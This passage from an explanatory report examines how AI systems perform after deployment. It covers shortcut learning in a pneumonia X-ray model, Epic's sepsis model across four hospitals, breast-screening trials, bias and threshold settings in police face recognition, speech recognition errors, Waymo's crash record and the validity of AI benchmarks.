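- Two different companies built the three features and trained them on different data, and each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them.
- Recruiters and managers at each employer decide whom to reject.
- There is no evidence that the features scored most of the 15,000 people who joined the age claim.
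- The applicants' expert had no data on age and gave no opinion on causation.
- Applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and at nearly 500 that hadn't.

These are one party's claims, and the court has made no finding on them. The last may be the most informative because it compares employers with and without the software, which is close to what a researcher would want. But it relies on the applicants' own declarations. Rejection rates measured for each group before and after employers switched a feature on would be much stronger evidence.

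Having people make the final decision is also a weaker safeguard against bias than it sounds. Roy and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which a language model's biased recommendations changed the choices of the people reviewing them. How much Workday's scores influenced recruiters has to be established with evidence, and it may differ between employers.

The audits can't settle the case in either direction, because the researchers tested general-purpose chat models rather than Workday's features. The applicants say those features learned from past hiring data, which could carry over the preferences of human recruiters. The finding that recent chat models tend to favour women and Black-sounding names is therefore poor evidence that Workday's software does the same. Workday says its technology looks only at job qualifications and that it tests its products for harm to protected groups. On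 9 March 2027, Judge Lin will hear arguments on whether the claims can proceed collectively.

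## What happened when medical models were used in new hospitals?

Several research teams have followed patients in hospitals that use AI. One pneumonia classifier had learned to recognise hospitals. In a randomised trial of breast screening, radiologists with AI support found more cancers than radiologists without it. Most other results are harder to interpret because the studies' designs differ as much as their outcomes.

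### Four kinds of evidence

*External validation* means testing a finished model on data from a place or time that played no part in its development. Researchers usually do this retrospectively, with stored records. Retrospective tests are cheap and can cover many hospitals, but nobody acted on the model's output, so some outcomes are unknown. For example, if a model flags an old mammogram that two radiologists had cleared, the woman would not have been recalled for more tests, and the records may not show whether she had cancer.

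*Silent running* feeds live data to a model but hides its output from staff. It can reveal problems that don't show up in stored records, such as blood results that arrive too late to use. Researchers at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center checked a model that predicts low blood sugar against live records every day, according to HealthDay's *Model IDs Inpatients at Risk for Hypoglycemia Within 24 Hours* (2026). The model's performance stayed stable, though only about 23% of its warnings were correct.

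A *before-and-after comparison* measures care before and after staff start using the model. Any difference reflects how staff use the model's output, but also everything else that changed in the meantime, such as staffing or the mix of patients.

A *randomised trial* assigns patients by chance to care with or without the model. It gives the best evidence on whether the model improves care, at least in the places that took part.

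This ranking is about benefit to patients. For measuring accuracy alone, running a model with its alerts hidden from staff can be better than a live study, because staff who see an alert may order the tests that lead to the diagnosis.

### A pneumonia model that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained copies of CheXNet on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or both. They tested the copies retrospectively at each hospital and at a third network in Indiana. The table gives AUROCs.

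| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on both collections performs very well on the pooled test but only moderately well at each hospital separately, because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH. About 92% of the pneumonia cases in the pooled test came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other images came from NIH. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking at the lungs, puts a random pneumonia image above a random image without pneumonia about 73% of the time. In another 25% of these pairs, both images come from the same hospital and the pair counts as half, so the rule's AUROC is about 0.86, close to the 0.861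 that Zech and colleagues measured.

A network trained to identify which hospital an image came from was correct for more than 99.9% of the images from NIH and Mount Sinai. It used a metal marker that technicians place beside the patient, but cropping out the marker wouldn't have hidden the source, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify it with at least 95% confidence.

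Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, to show that differences in prevalence caused the problem. Pneumonia affected 5% of patients in every set, and only the share of those cases from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUROC, both hospitals pooled | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
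| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

Training on the balanced set gave the lowest score at the hospitals that supplied the training data and the highest in Indiana. The Indiana collection had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so each of its scores is uncertain by roughly ±0.09, but for the unbalanced sets the gap between the training hospitals and Indiana is too large to be chance.

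The problem also occurs within a single hospital. A network distinguished images taken in Mount Sinai's emergency department from those taken on its wards with 100% accuracy, partly because the two used scanners from different makers. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers noticed the difference in the images only when they looked through them by hand.

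Mount Sinai's rate of pneumonia was high partly because its scans were labelled as pneumonia whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility. Zech and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of this labelling from real differences between the patients.

### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

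Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the Epic Sepsis Model on the records of 27,697 patients. Its AUROC was 0.63, well below what Epic had reported, and it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic disputed the study. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong but objected that it defined sepsis by billing codes. Results varied in later tests elsewhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites AUROCs from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83.

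The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics usually already suspect an infection, so the input is a shortcut, much like the chest drain in a pneumothorax X-ray.

The second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022, uses a different type of model and lets each hospital fine-tune it on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems just after they switched. The new version triggered the alerts while the old one ran silently. The new version did better at every site, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

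| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | AUROC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 39% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 44% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory (Georgia) | 3.5% | 72% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 1.8% | 60% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

All four had fine-tuned the model, but the same score still meant different things in different places. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of sepsis cases, perhaps far fewer. The model also did best where most cases began in the emergency department. Wong, Currey and colleagues suspect that sepsis acquired during a hospital stay is harder to predict.

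The 60% figure excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour of a visit, before they had a blood count, because Epic advises against using scores from that window. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the threshold of 14 catches about 42% of cases at Michigan, and the threshold of 37 catches about 54% at Emory.

The share of correct alerts depends heavily on the time window used to judge them. The last column of the table gives the share of flagged patients who developed sepsis at any point in their stay. But the model gives a new score every 15 minutes, and a nurse who sees a high one wants to know about the next few hours. Only 2% to 4% of the scores above the threshold preceded sepsis within four hours. Over a 12-hour window, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours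 reduces their number but doesn't make them more accurate.

The live results may make the new version look better than it is. The study counted an infection as suspected when a doctor ordered both a culture and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, and it then counts as correct. Only the new version's alerts were visible, so this would favour it over the old one. Wong, Currey and colleagues reply that the rate of sepsis didn't change after the switch and that staff were used to alerts from the old version. They would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for care. The study wasn't designed to show whether fewer patients died.

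### Eye screening in Thai clinics

An accurate model can still hinder clinical work. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, Beede and colleagues (2020) observed nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand using a Google system that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 photographs as too poor to grade. Many clinics had no room dark enough to take good photographs.

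The system abstained, as a cautious model should, but nurses then had to refer patients to a specialist elsewhere, even when they could see nothing wrong in the photograph. For patients, the referral could mean losing a day's work. Slow internet connections also held up the queue, because the system had to upload every image.

### Breast screening in Sweden and Germany

In most European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could safely reduce that work. It used a commercial model that scores each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, two read those scored 10, and the AI marked suspicious areas. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

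The main worry was interval cancers, those that screening misses and that appear before the next appointment. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the trial's final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The detection rates in the table come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), and the group sizes from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

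| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. The trial was designed to rule out a rise of more than 20% in interval cancers, and it narrowly did so. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the other group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that the AI reduced interval cancers by 12%, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.41).

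Sensitivity here counts only known cancers. The rates work out to about 75 more cancers found at screening in the AI group and about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would not have caused symptoms before the next appointment. Some were probably found early, which is the purpose of screening, and others might never have done harm. The expert panel in the European paper leans towards a real benefit, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and hadn't reached the lymph nodes. Results from the women's next screening round would help settle the question.

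The trial's findings apply to the version of the model it used. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) found that a newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers detected at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one. Upgrading the model may therefore change which women's scans get a second reader.

The German PRAIM study is larger and covers more places, but it wasn't randomised. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites by 119 radiologists, on equipment from five manufacturers. The radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI. The AI labelled some examinations as normal, and if a radiologist cleared one that the AI had rated highly suspicious, it showed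 an alert prompting a second look.

After adjustment, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, and 37.4 women per 1,000 were called back for further tests with AI, compared with 38.3 without. Before adjustment, detection was 6.4 with AI and 6.0 without, and more women were called back with AI (44.5 against 38.4). The adjustment was needed because radiologists had tended to use the AI on examinations that it rated normal. A placebo analysis, which should have shown no effect if the correction worked, found a difference of only 0.8%.

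The AI's alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses, about 12% of the cancers in the AI group, though the other radiologist might have caught some of them. Radiologists found 20 cancers in examinations that the AI had labelled normal. The AI group had about one extra cancer diagnosis per 1,000 women, but about 60% of the extra cancers were confined to the milk ducts, and such cancers don't always become dangerous. The rise in invasive cancers alone was not statistically significant. Vara, which makes the AI, employs some of the researchers.

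### A delirium model at a second hospital

Delirium is sudden confusion, common in older hospital patients, and staff often miss it. *Machine Learning Multimodal Model for Delirium Risk Stratification* (Friedman, Parchure and colleagues, 2025) describes a model built for Mount Sinai Hospital that uses test results and clinical notes to identify patients at high risk. A trained team then assesses those patients first.

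The model's AUROC was 0.82 on stored records and 0.94 in live use. Models seldom do better in live use than in testing, and the way the researchers counted cases may explain the increase. Every patient in the test on stored records had been formally assessed for delirium. In live use the model scored 19,615 admissions, but the team assessed only 3,031 in the same period. The published error rates imply about 540 cases of delirium, close to the 519 that the team found, so the researchers seem to have counted every unassessed patient as free of delirium. If so, when the model wrongly rated a patient as low risk and nobody checked that patient as a result, the error would count as a correct prediction.

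Friedman and colleagues also compared the 13 months before the model with the 13 months after. The median monthly share of assessments that found delirium rose from 4.4% to 17.2%. Some of that rise was inevitable because the team stopped assessing everyone and started with the patients at highest risk. The number of patients found to have delirium is a better measure, and it rose from 184 to 519 even though the team assessed fewer people. But the two periods were four years apart, and the later patients were sicker and stayed about twice as long.

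The same model then went live without retraining at Mount Sinai Morningside, another hospital in the group. *AI Delirium Model Survives External Hospital Testing* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the results, which appeared in *JAMA Network Open*. The model's AUROC was 0.91, and the share of assessments that found delirium rose from 9.2% to 19.6%. Only 25.9% of flagged patients had delirium, but this was higher than the 19.4% at the original hospital, probably because delirium was more common at Morningside.

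Yesil concludes that such models can keep their accuracy across hospitals without local tuning. Moving a model once within one hospital group is weak evidence for that. If Morningside also counted unassessed patients as healthy, both AUROCs are too high. Neither study shows that patients did better. A randomised trial of a different delirium model is under way at 13 hospitals in Ontario, according to Narcity's *Delirium is often missed by health providers* (2026).

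### What separated the successes from the failures?

Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish these cases, and neither do false alarms. The second version of Epic's sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.90 at Emory, and 25% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The delirium model had nearly the same figures at Morningside, 0.91 and 25.9%. In Germany, only 17.9% of the women called back with AI support had cancer, but this was an improvement on the 14.9% without AI.

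The breast studies compared radiologists who had the AI with radiologists who didn't, while Zech and colleagues and the sepsis researchers tested the model alone. Whether a model keeps its accuracy in a new hospital doesn't determine whether it improves on existing care. The breast studies are weak evidence about distribution shift because they don't compare the AI's accuracy at the sites that used it with its accuracy on the data it was developed on.

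The response to an alarm probably matters as much. A woman called back from screening goes to a dedicated clinic, and a patient flagged for delirium gets a standard assessment from a trained team, but a sepsis alert goes to whoever is on duty. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend a similar intermediate step, such as a quick check by the bedside nurse.

Standard inputs help but aren't enough. German screening takes the same four views of every woman under a national guideline, whereas a sepsis score depends on how soon a hospital draws blood. But chest X-rays are also fairly standard, and the pneumonia model still detected which hospital they came from. The sepsis model clearly needed local thresholds, because the score required to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across hospitals. No study varied one of these conditions while holding the rest constant, and the diseases also differ,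 so their relative importance is a matter of judgement.

### Has anyone tested a debiasing method in live care?

These hospital studies checked for unequal performance, but none tried to correct it. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that the sepsis model's accuracy in each group varied mostly with how common sepsis was in that group, with no clear further difference by age, sex, race or ethnicity. The gain in sensitivity in MASAI was consistent across age and breast density, and detection in PRAIM rose by 12% to 23% in every subgroup by age, density and screening round.

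The medical evidence for methods such as Group DRO and DANN comes from stored images, as in the X-ray comparison by Yang and colleagues. All four health systems fine-tuned their sepsis models on local patients before the alerts went live, which is the closest any of these hospitals came to correcting for distribution shift. Nobody ran an untuned copy alongside, so the effect of fine-tuning is unknown. The hospitals did run Epic's old model silently beside the new one, and the same setup would work for comparing an ordinary model with a debiased one.

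## What happened in face recognition, speech recognition and driving?

Face recognition has the longest public record of error rates by race and sex, and its best algorithms have improved greatly. British police still used a biased system for years, partly because they kept an old version of the software and partly because of one adjustable setting. Speech recognition has a thinner record. Driverless cars have a good crash record so far, but they have repeated some unusual mistakes.

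### The early audits

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph, using 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs were wrong for at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but one was wrong for 34.7% of darker-skinned women. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test after all three companies had updated their products. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon's program, which the first audit had not included, was wrong for 31% of darker-skinned women.

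Guessing someone's sex is a different task from recognising who they are. Recognition software compares two photographs and gives a similarity score. In a *one-to-one* comparison, such as unlocking a phone, the software checks a face against one stored picture. In a *one-to-many* search, it checks a face against a database. In a false negative, the software fails to link two pictures of the same person, and in a false positive, it links pictures of two different people.

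The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition algorithms that companies submit. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) reports NIST's tests of 189 algorithms on 18.27 million images. In one-to-many searches, African American women were more likely than other groups to receive a false positive.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a page of running results, gives different causes for the two kinds of error. False negatives depend heavily on the photograph. A camera that underexposes dark skin or sits too high for short people will cause more false negatives for them. False positives differ between groups even when the pictures are excellent, because an algorithm may give two strangers from one group a higher similarity score than two strangers from another. This can happen when the training data has too few faces from a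 group.

In slides on results up to 2026, Grother calls the improvement in accuracy "broad" and "durable", and lists using an old algorithm as a risk.

### How a threshold reopens the gap

Police usually set the software to return only candidates whose score exceeds a *match threshold*. Suppose the scores for pairs of strangers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the average is 0.50 in one group and 0.55 in another. With a threshold of 0.8, about 0.1% of comparisons in the first group and 0.6% in the second produce a false match. With a threshold of 0.7, the figures are 2.3% and 6.7%. Lowering the threshold widens the gap between the groups from about half a percentage point to more than four, even though the algorithm is the same.

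The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) measured this effect in the Cognitec algorithm used by the UK's Police National Database. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, and added about 180,000 police custody photographs, split evenly between six groups by sex and ethnicity. It then searched for the volunteers, with and without their pictures in the database.

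With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, so by that measure it was almost perfect for everyone. But a search with no threshold always returns somebody, even when the person isn't in the database. The table shows the results when the laboratory applied a threshold.

| Threshold | Right person found: Black women | Right person found: white women | Absent person, wrong candidate returned: Black women | Absent person, wrong candidate returned: white women |
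|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 90.1% | 92.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 98.0% | 96.8% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.4% | 98.6% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 98.9% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.7% | 99.5% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

Suppose a police force searches for 1,000 Black women, half of whom are in the database. At a match threshold of 0.85, it finds 490 of the 500 who are there, and six of the other 500 searches return the wrong person. At 0.70, it finds eight or nine more of the women in the database, but 358 of the other 500 searches return the wrong person. For 1,000 white women, lowering the threshold by the same amount adds about 13 correct matches and 75 wrong ones.

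The test probably overstates the software's accuracy in one respect, since most of the photographs were sharp and well posed, unlike many images from security cameras. The real database is also about a hundred times larger, which gives the software more chances to find a lookalike. But the real database isn't evenly split between groups, and a group with fewer photographs in it offers fewer lookalikes.

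The laboratory also recalculated its results as if police searches followed the pattern of arrests in England and Wales. Black women account for 1% of those arrests but made up 9% of the top-ranked wrong candidates at a threshold of 0.70. White men account for 69% of the arrests and made up 29% of those candidates. Even so, the mix of people searched for changed the list of wrong candidates more than the algorithm's bias did.

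### What the police did with the setting

*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. It lowered the threshold again after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. According to the council's documents, the higher threshold had cut the share of searches returning a possible match from 56% to 14%.

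That fall is much bigger than expected from the laboratory's test, where moving from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about seven correct matches in 100. Either genuine matches score much lower on real crime images than on the laboratory's photographs, or many of the lost leads were wrong. The forces could have found out which by checking a sample of old searches against case outcomes. But according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, police inspectors found in 2026 that forces generally couldn't show that the searches improved their work.

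The Home Office and the council wouldn't tell the journalists which threshold is in use. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports that the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches at the police setting. In the laboratory's combined results for all groups, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the gap between Black and white women is at least ten points.

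The ministry's main defence is that a trained operator and an investigator both check every match. The inspectors found that investigators didn't always look for other evidence before acting on a match. The inspectors couldn't establish whether the bias had led to wrongful arrests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests from bad matches in the United States by March 2026.

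The police were also slow to get better software. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that the database ran version 5.5 when 5.9 was current, and Cognitec says the later versions are much less biased. The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from another company, Idemia, and says it can run at settings with no significant difference between groups. The department first expected to introduce the algorithm in 2026, but according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*, police will now get it in 2027.

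### Live cameras in the street

Live face recognition systems compare the faces of passers-by with a *watchlist* of wanted people. Their record has improved since the first trials. *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* (Thompson, 2019) reported that only eight of 42 matches in six London trials were correct. In 2024–25, 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts were correct, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. The force used a threshold of 0.6 on its software's scale, only slightly above the 0.58 at which an earlier laboratory test of that software found significantly more false positives for Black people.

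Essex Police use a different system, made by Corsight. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested it on video of volunteers walking past police cameras in London and Cardiff. At a threshold of 55, which some forces have used, it recognised 89% of the volunteers. With a watchlist of 18,000 faces, it would wrongly flag about one passer-by in 5,700. The laboratory found no significant difference between groups and judged the system equitable at that setting.

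This verdict rests on seven false alerts, involving three people. The published rates imply that one Black woman set off five of them, on about half of her walks past the cameras. Seven alerts are too few to show or rule out a difference between groups. At a threshold of 50, there were 21 false alerts, and the difference was significant. The laboratory estimated that the system would then mistakenly flag about one Black woman in 375, while police guidance suggests fewer than one person in 1,000. With a watchlist of 1,800 faces, the same threshold passed.

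The recognition rate was much lower in an Essex test, in which University of Cambridge researchers had 188 actors walk past working police vans in Chelmsford. At the same threshold of 55, the system identified 50.7% of those on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. The laboratory's volunteers had walked in bright weather and had been told not to look down at their phones, and even then recognition ranged from 84% to 93% between days. Nobody has shown which differences account for the rest of the drop.

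Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the system recognised Black actors on the watchlist significantly more often than others. Four of the six people it misidentified were Black, although Black people made up a quarter of the actors. If ethnicity made no difference, at least four of the six would be Black about 4% of the time.

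Essex Police paused the cameras, revised their procedures and started again in April 2026. Corsight has since announced 353,000 scans without a false match, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. At the false-alert rate the laboratory measured with a watchlist of 18,000 faces, that many scans would produce about 60 false alerts, so the police probably used a smaller watchlist or stricter settings. The announced figures don't measure how many wanted people the cameras failed to recognise.

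### Speech recognition

Researchers score a transcript by its *word error rate*, which is the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says ten words and the software mishears one, leaves out one and adds one, the rate is 30%.

In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The software made at least one error for every two words in more than a fifth of the clips from Black speakers, compared with fewer than 2% of the clips from white speakers.

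To test whether the gap came from vocabulary and grammar or from pronunciation, the researchers compared identical short phrases spoken by both groups. The relative gap was just as large, which suggests that it came from the part of the software that turns sound into words. However, the Black and white speakers came from different towns and interview collections, so region and recording conditions may have contributed.

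Those results describe products from 2019, and the technology has changed since. OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, was trained on a far larger and more varied collection of audio from the web. *Evaluating OpenAI's Whisper ASR* (Graham and Roll, 2024) still found that it transcribed North American accents better than British or Australian ones, and native speakers of English better than non-native speakers.

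Whisper also introduced a kind of error that word error rate doesn't convey well. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 13,140 clips of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Whisper invented whole phrases in about 1% of the clips. The rate was 1.7% for people with aphasia and 1.2% for the others. People with aphasia pause for longer, and the inventions tended to occur in clips with long silences. An invented sentence in a medical record could do more harm than several misheard words, although word error rate counts both only as wrong words.

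Speech recognisers, like CLIP, do better when their training data covers the cases they will be used on. The Speech Accessibility Project collected over 400 hours of speech from more than 500 people with speech disabilities, and ran a 2025 competition to build recognisers from these recordings. Twelve of the 22 teams beat an unmodified version of Whisper, and the winner's word error rate was 8.1%.

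### Do driverless cars crash less than people?

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, has the largest published record of driving with nobody at the wheel. Its crashes per mile can't be compared directly with those of human drivers, because companies must report even minor collisions, whereas many human crashes never reach police records. Driverless taxis also work mostly in busy parts of cities.

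Suppose a fleet drives 80% of its miles in a city centre, where people have six crashes per million miles, and 20% in suburbs, where they have two. Human drivers do 20% of their miles in the centre and 80% in the suburbs, so they average 2.8 crashes per million miles. If the fleet has four, its crash rate is 43% higher than the human average. But people who drove where the fleet drives would average 5.2, so the fleet's rate is 23% lower than theirs.

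*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) matched human crash rates to the places where Waymo's cars drove and added an estimate of unreported injuries. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than the human benchmark (95% confidence interval 39% to 99%), and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions.

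The researchers work for Waymo, and their estimate of how many human crashes go unreported affects the results for minor injuries. That correction alone can't explain such a large reduction, and serious crashes rarely go unreported. The miles came from Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, which have little snow, so they are weak evidence about winter driving elsewhere.

### Rare situations

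In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards at an angle across two lanes, and the software mispredicted where it would go. Because every car in the fleet runs the same software, they can all make the same mistake, which is less likely among human drivers. Waymo recalled the software to correct the error.

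School buses were a more persistent problem. American drivers must stop when a school bus puts out its stop sign to let children cross. By early December 2025, the Austin school district had counted about 20 cases that school year in which a Waymo car drove past a stopped bus. Some happened after Waymo had updated its software to prevent this. Waymo then recalled about 3,000 vehicles. None of these cases injured anyone, so they don't appear in the injury statistics, although passing a stopped school bus puts children at risk.

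Unusual events can also affect many cars at once. When a power cut switched off traffic lights across San Francisco later that month, Waymo's cars could treat the dark junctions as four-way stops. But some sent requests for remote staff to confirm that this was right, and a backlog formed. Cars stood still in the road until the company suspended the service.

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a car run by Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after most collisions, but not when a person is under the car. California suspended the company's permit.

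### Why a small drop can mean a weak model

Developers can't wait for such events on the road, so they also test the software on recorded traffic. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *ControlledShifts*, did this for programs that predict where a vehicle will go next. They took about 45,000 scenes that Waymo had recorded and held back 15% of them in three different ways, so that the test scenes differed from the training scenes in one chosen respect:

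- **Background traffic:** scenes with the most road users who don't affect the car, which the researchers then deleted. The deletion shouldn't change a good prediction.
- **Risk:** scenes in which other road users came closest to creating danger for the car.
- **Road layout:** scenes on unusual types of road, mostly long, straight ones.

Each program proposes six possible paths, and the *final error* is the distance between the true end point and the nearest of the six predicted end points. The table compares Wayformer, an established prediction model, with a deliberately naive one that uses only the vehicle's past motion and has no map or information about other traffic.

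| What changed in the test scenes | Naive model, familiar → shifted | Wayformer, familiar → shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Background traffic | 11.4 m → 12.8 m (+12%) | 2.4 m → 2.9 m (+21%) |
| Risk | 11.0 m → 11.3 m (+3%) | 2.1 m → 2.4 m (+11%) |
| Road layout | 8.0 m → 7.7 m (−5%) | 2.7 m → 2.9 m (+8%) |

Percentage loss alone is a misleading measure of robustness. The naive model has the smallest loss in all three tests, yet its predictions are several metres off every time. It loses little because it never used the map or the other traffic, so changes to them barely affect it. Its predictions even improve on unusual roads, because those roads are straighter. A similar problem led Taori and colleagues to measure a model's accuracy as well as its height above the line.

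Navarro and colleagues therefore give each model two scores. *Quality* compares the model's errors with those of the naive model, and *stability* compares them with the errors it makes when the scenes are split at random. The two rankings were almost the reverse of each other. The researchers trained each model only once per test, so small differences between models could be due to chance.

Distance errors can also understate a loss of safety. In the risky scenes, Wayformer's final error rose by only 11%, but the share of scenes in which a predicted path came within 25 centimetres of another road user rose from 5.2% to 6.6%. AutoBot, a smaller model, had the largest relative increase on this measure, from 2.2% to 3.2%, but still had the fewest of these near-collisions of any model tested.

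## Is benchmark accuracy enough to establish reliable behaviour?

The case for trusting benchmark scores is that models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed a public leaderboard from July 2026 that scores models on twelve benchmarks, from science questions to imitations of paid office work. Across the 96 model configurations with all twelve scores, the average rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79, and every pair correlated positively. The benchmarks that imitate paid work correlated almost as strongly with the academic ones as with each other.

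A model's scores on some benchmarks can also be predicted fairly well from its scores on others. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) hid half of each model's scores and estimated them from the rest. For 35 of 49 benchmarks, the median error was below 15% of the true score. Together with accuracy on the line, this suggests that a buyer can pick the model with the best scores and expect it to behave best too.

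That is a reasonable way to choose between two models whose scores are far apart. But both studies compare benchmarks with other benchmarks, not with performance in use. Release date alone explained half of the variation in the main factor behind Zhu's scores. Newer models are better at most things, so two tests can correlate strongly even if neither covers what a particular user needs. A ranking also doesn't give a failure rate, so the best of ten models may still fail one time in five.

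### Does the test measure what its name suggests?

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the property each was designed to measure. Benchmarks for the same property should rank models in a similar order. Those for knowledge and reasoning did, but those for bias, refusing harmful requests and detecting unsafe content often didn't, and some pairs had near-zero or negative correlations.

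BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model. In one of its items, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model can get this wrong through prejudice or through poor reasoning, and accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. A higher BBQ score is therefore weak evidence that a model will treat two job applicants alike.

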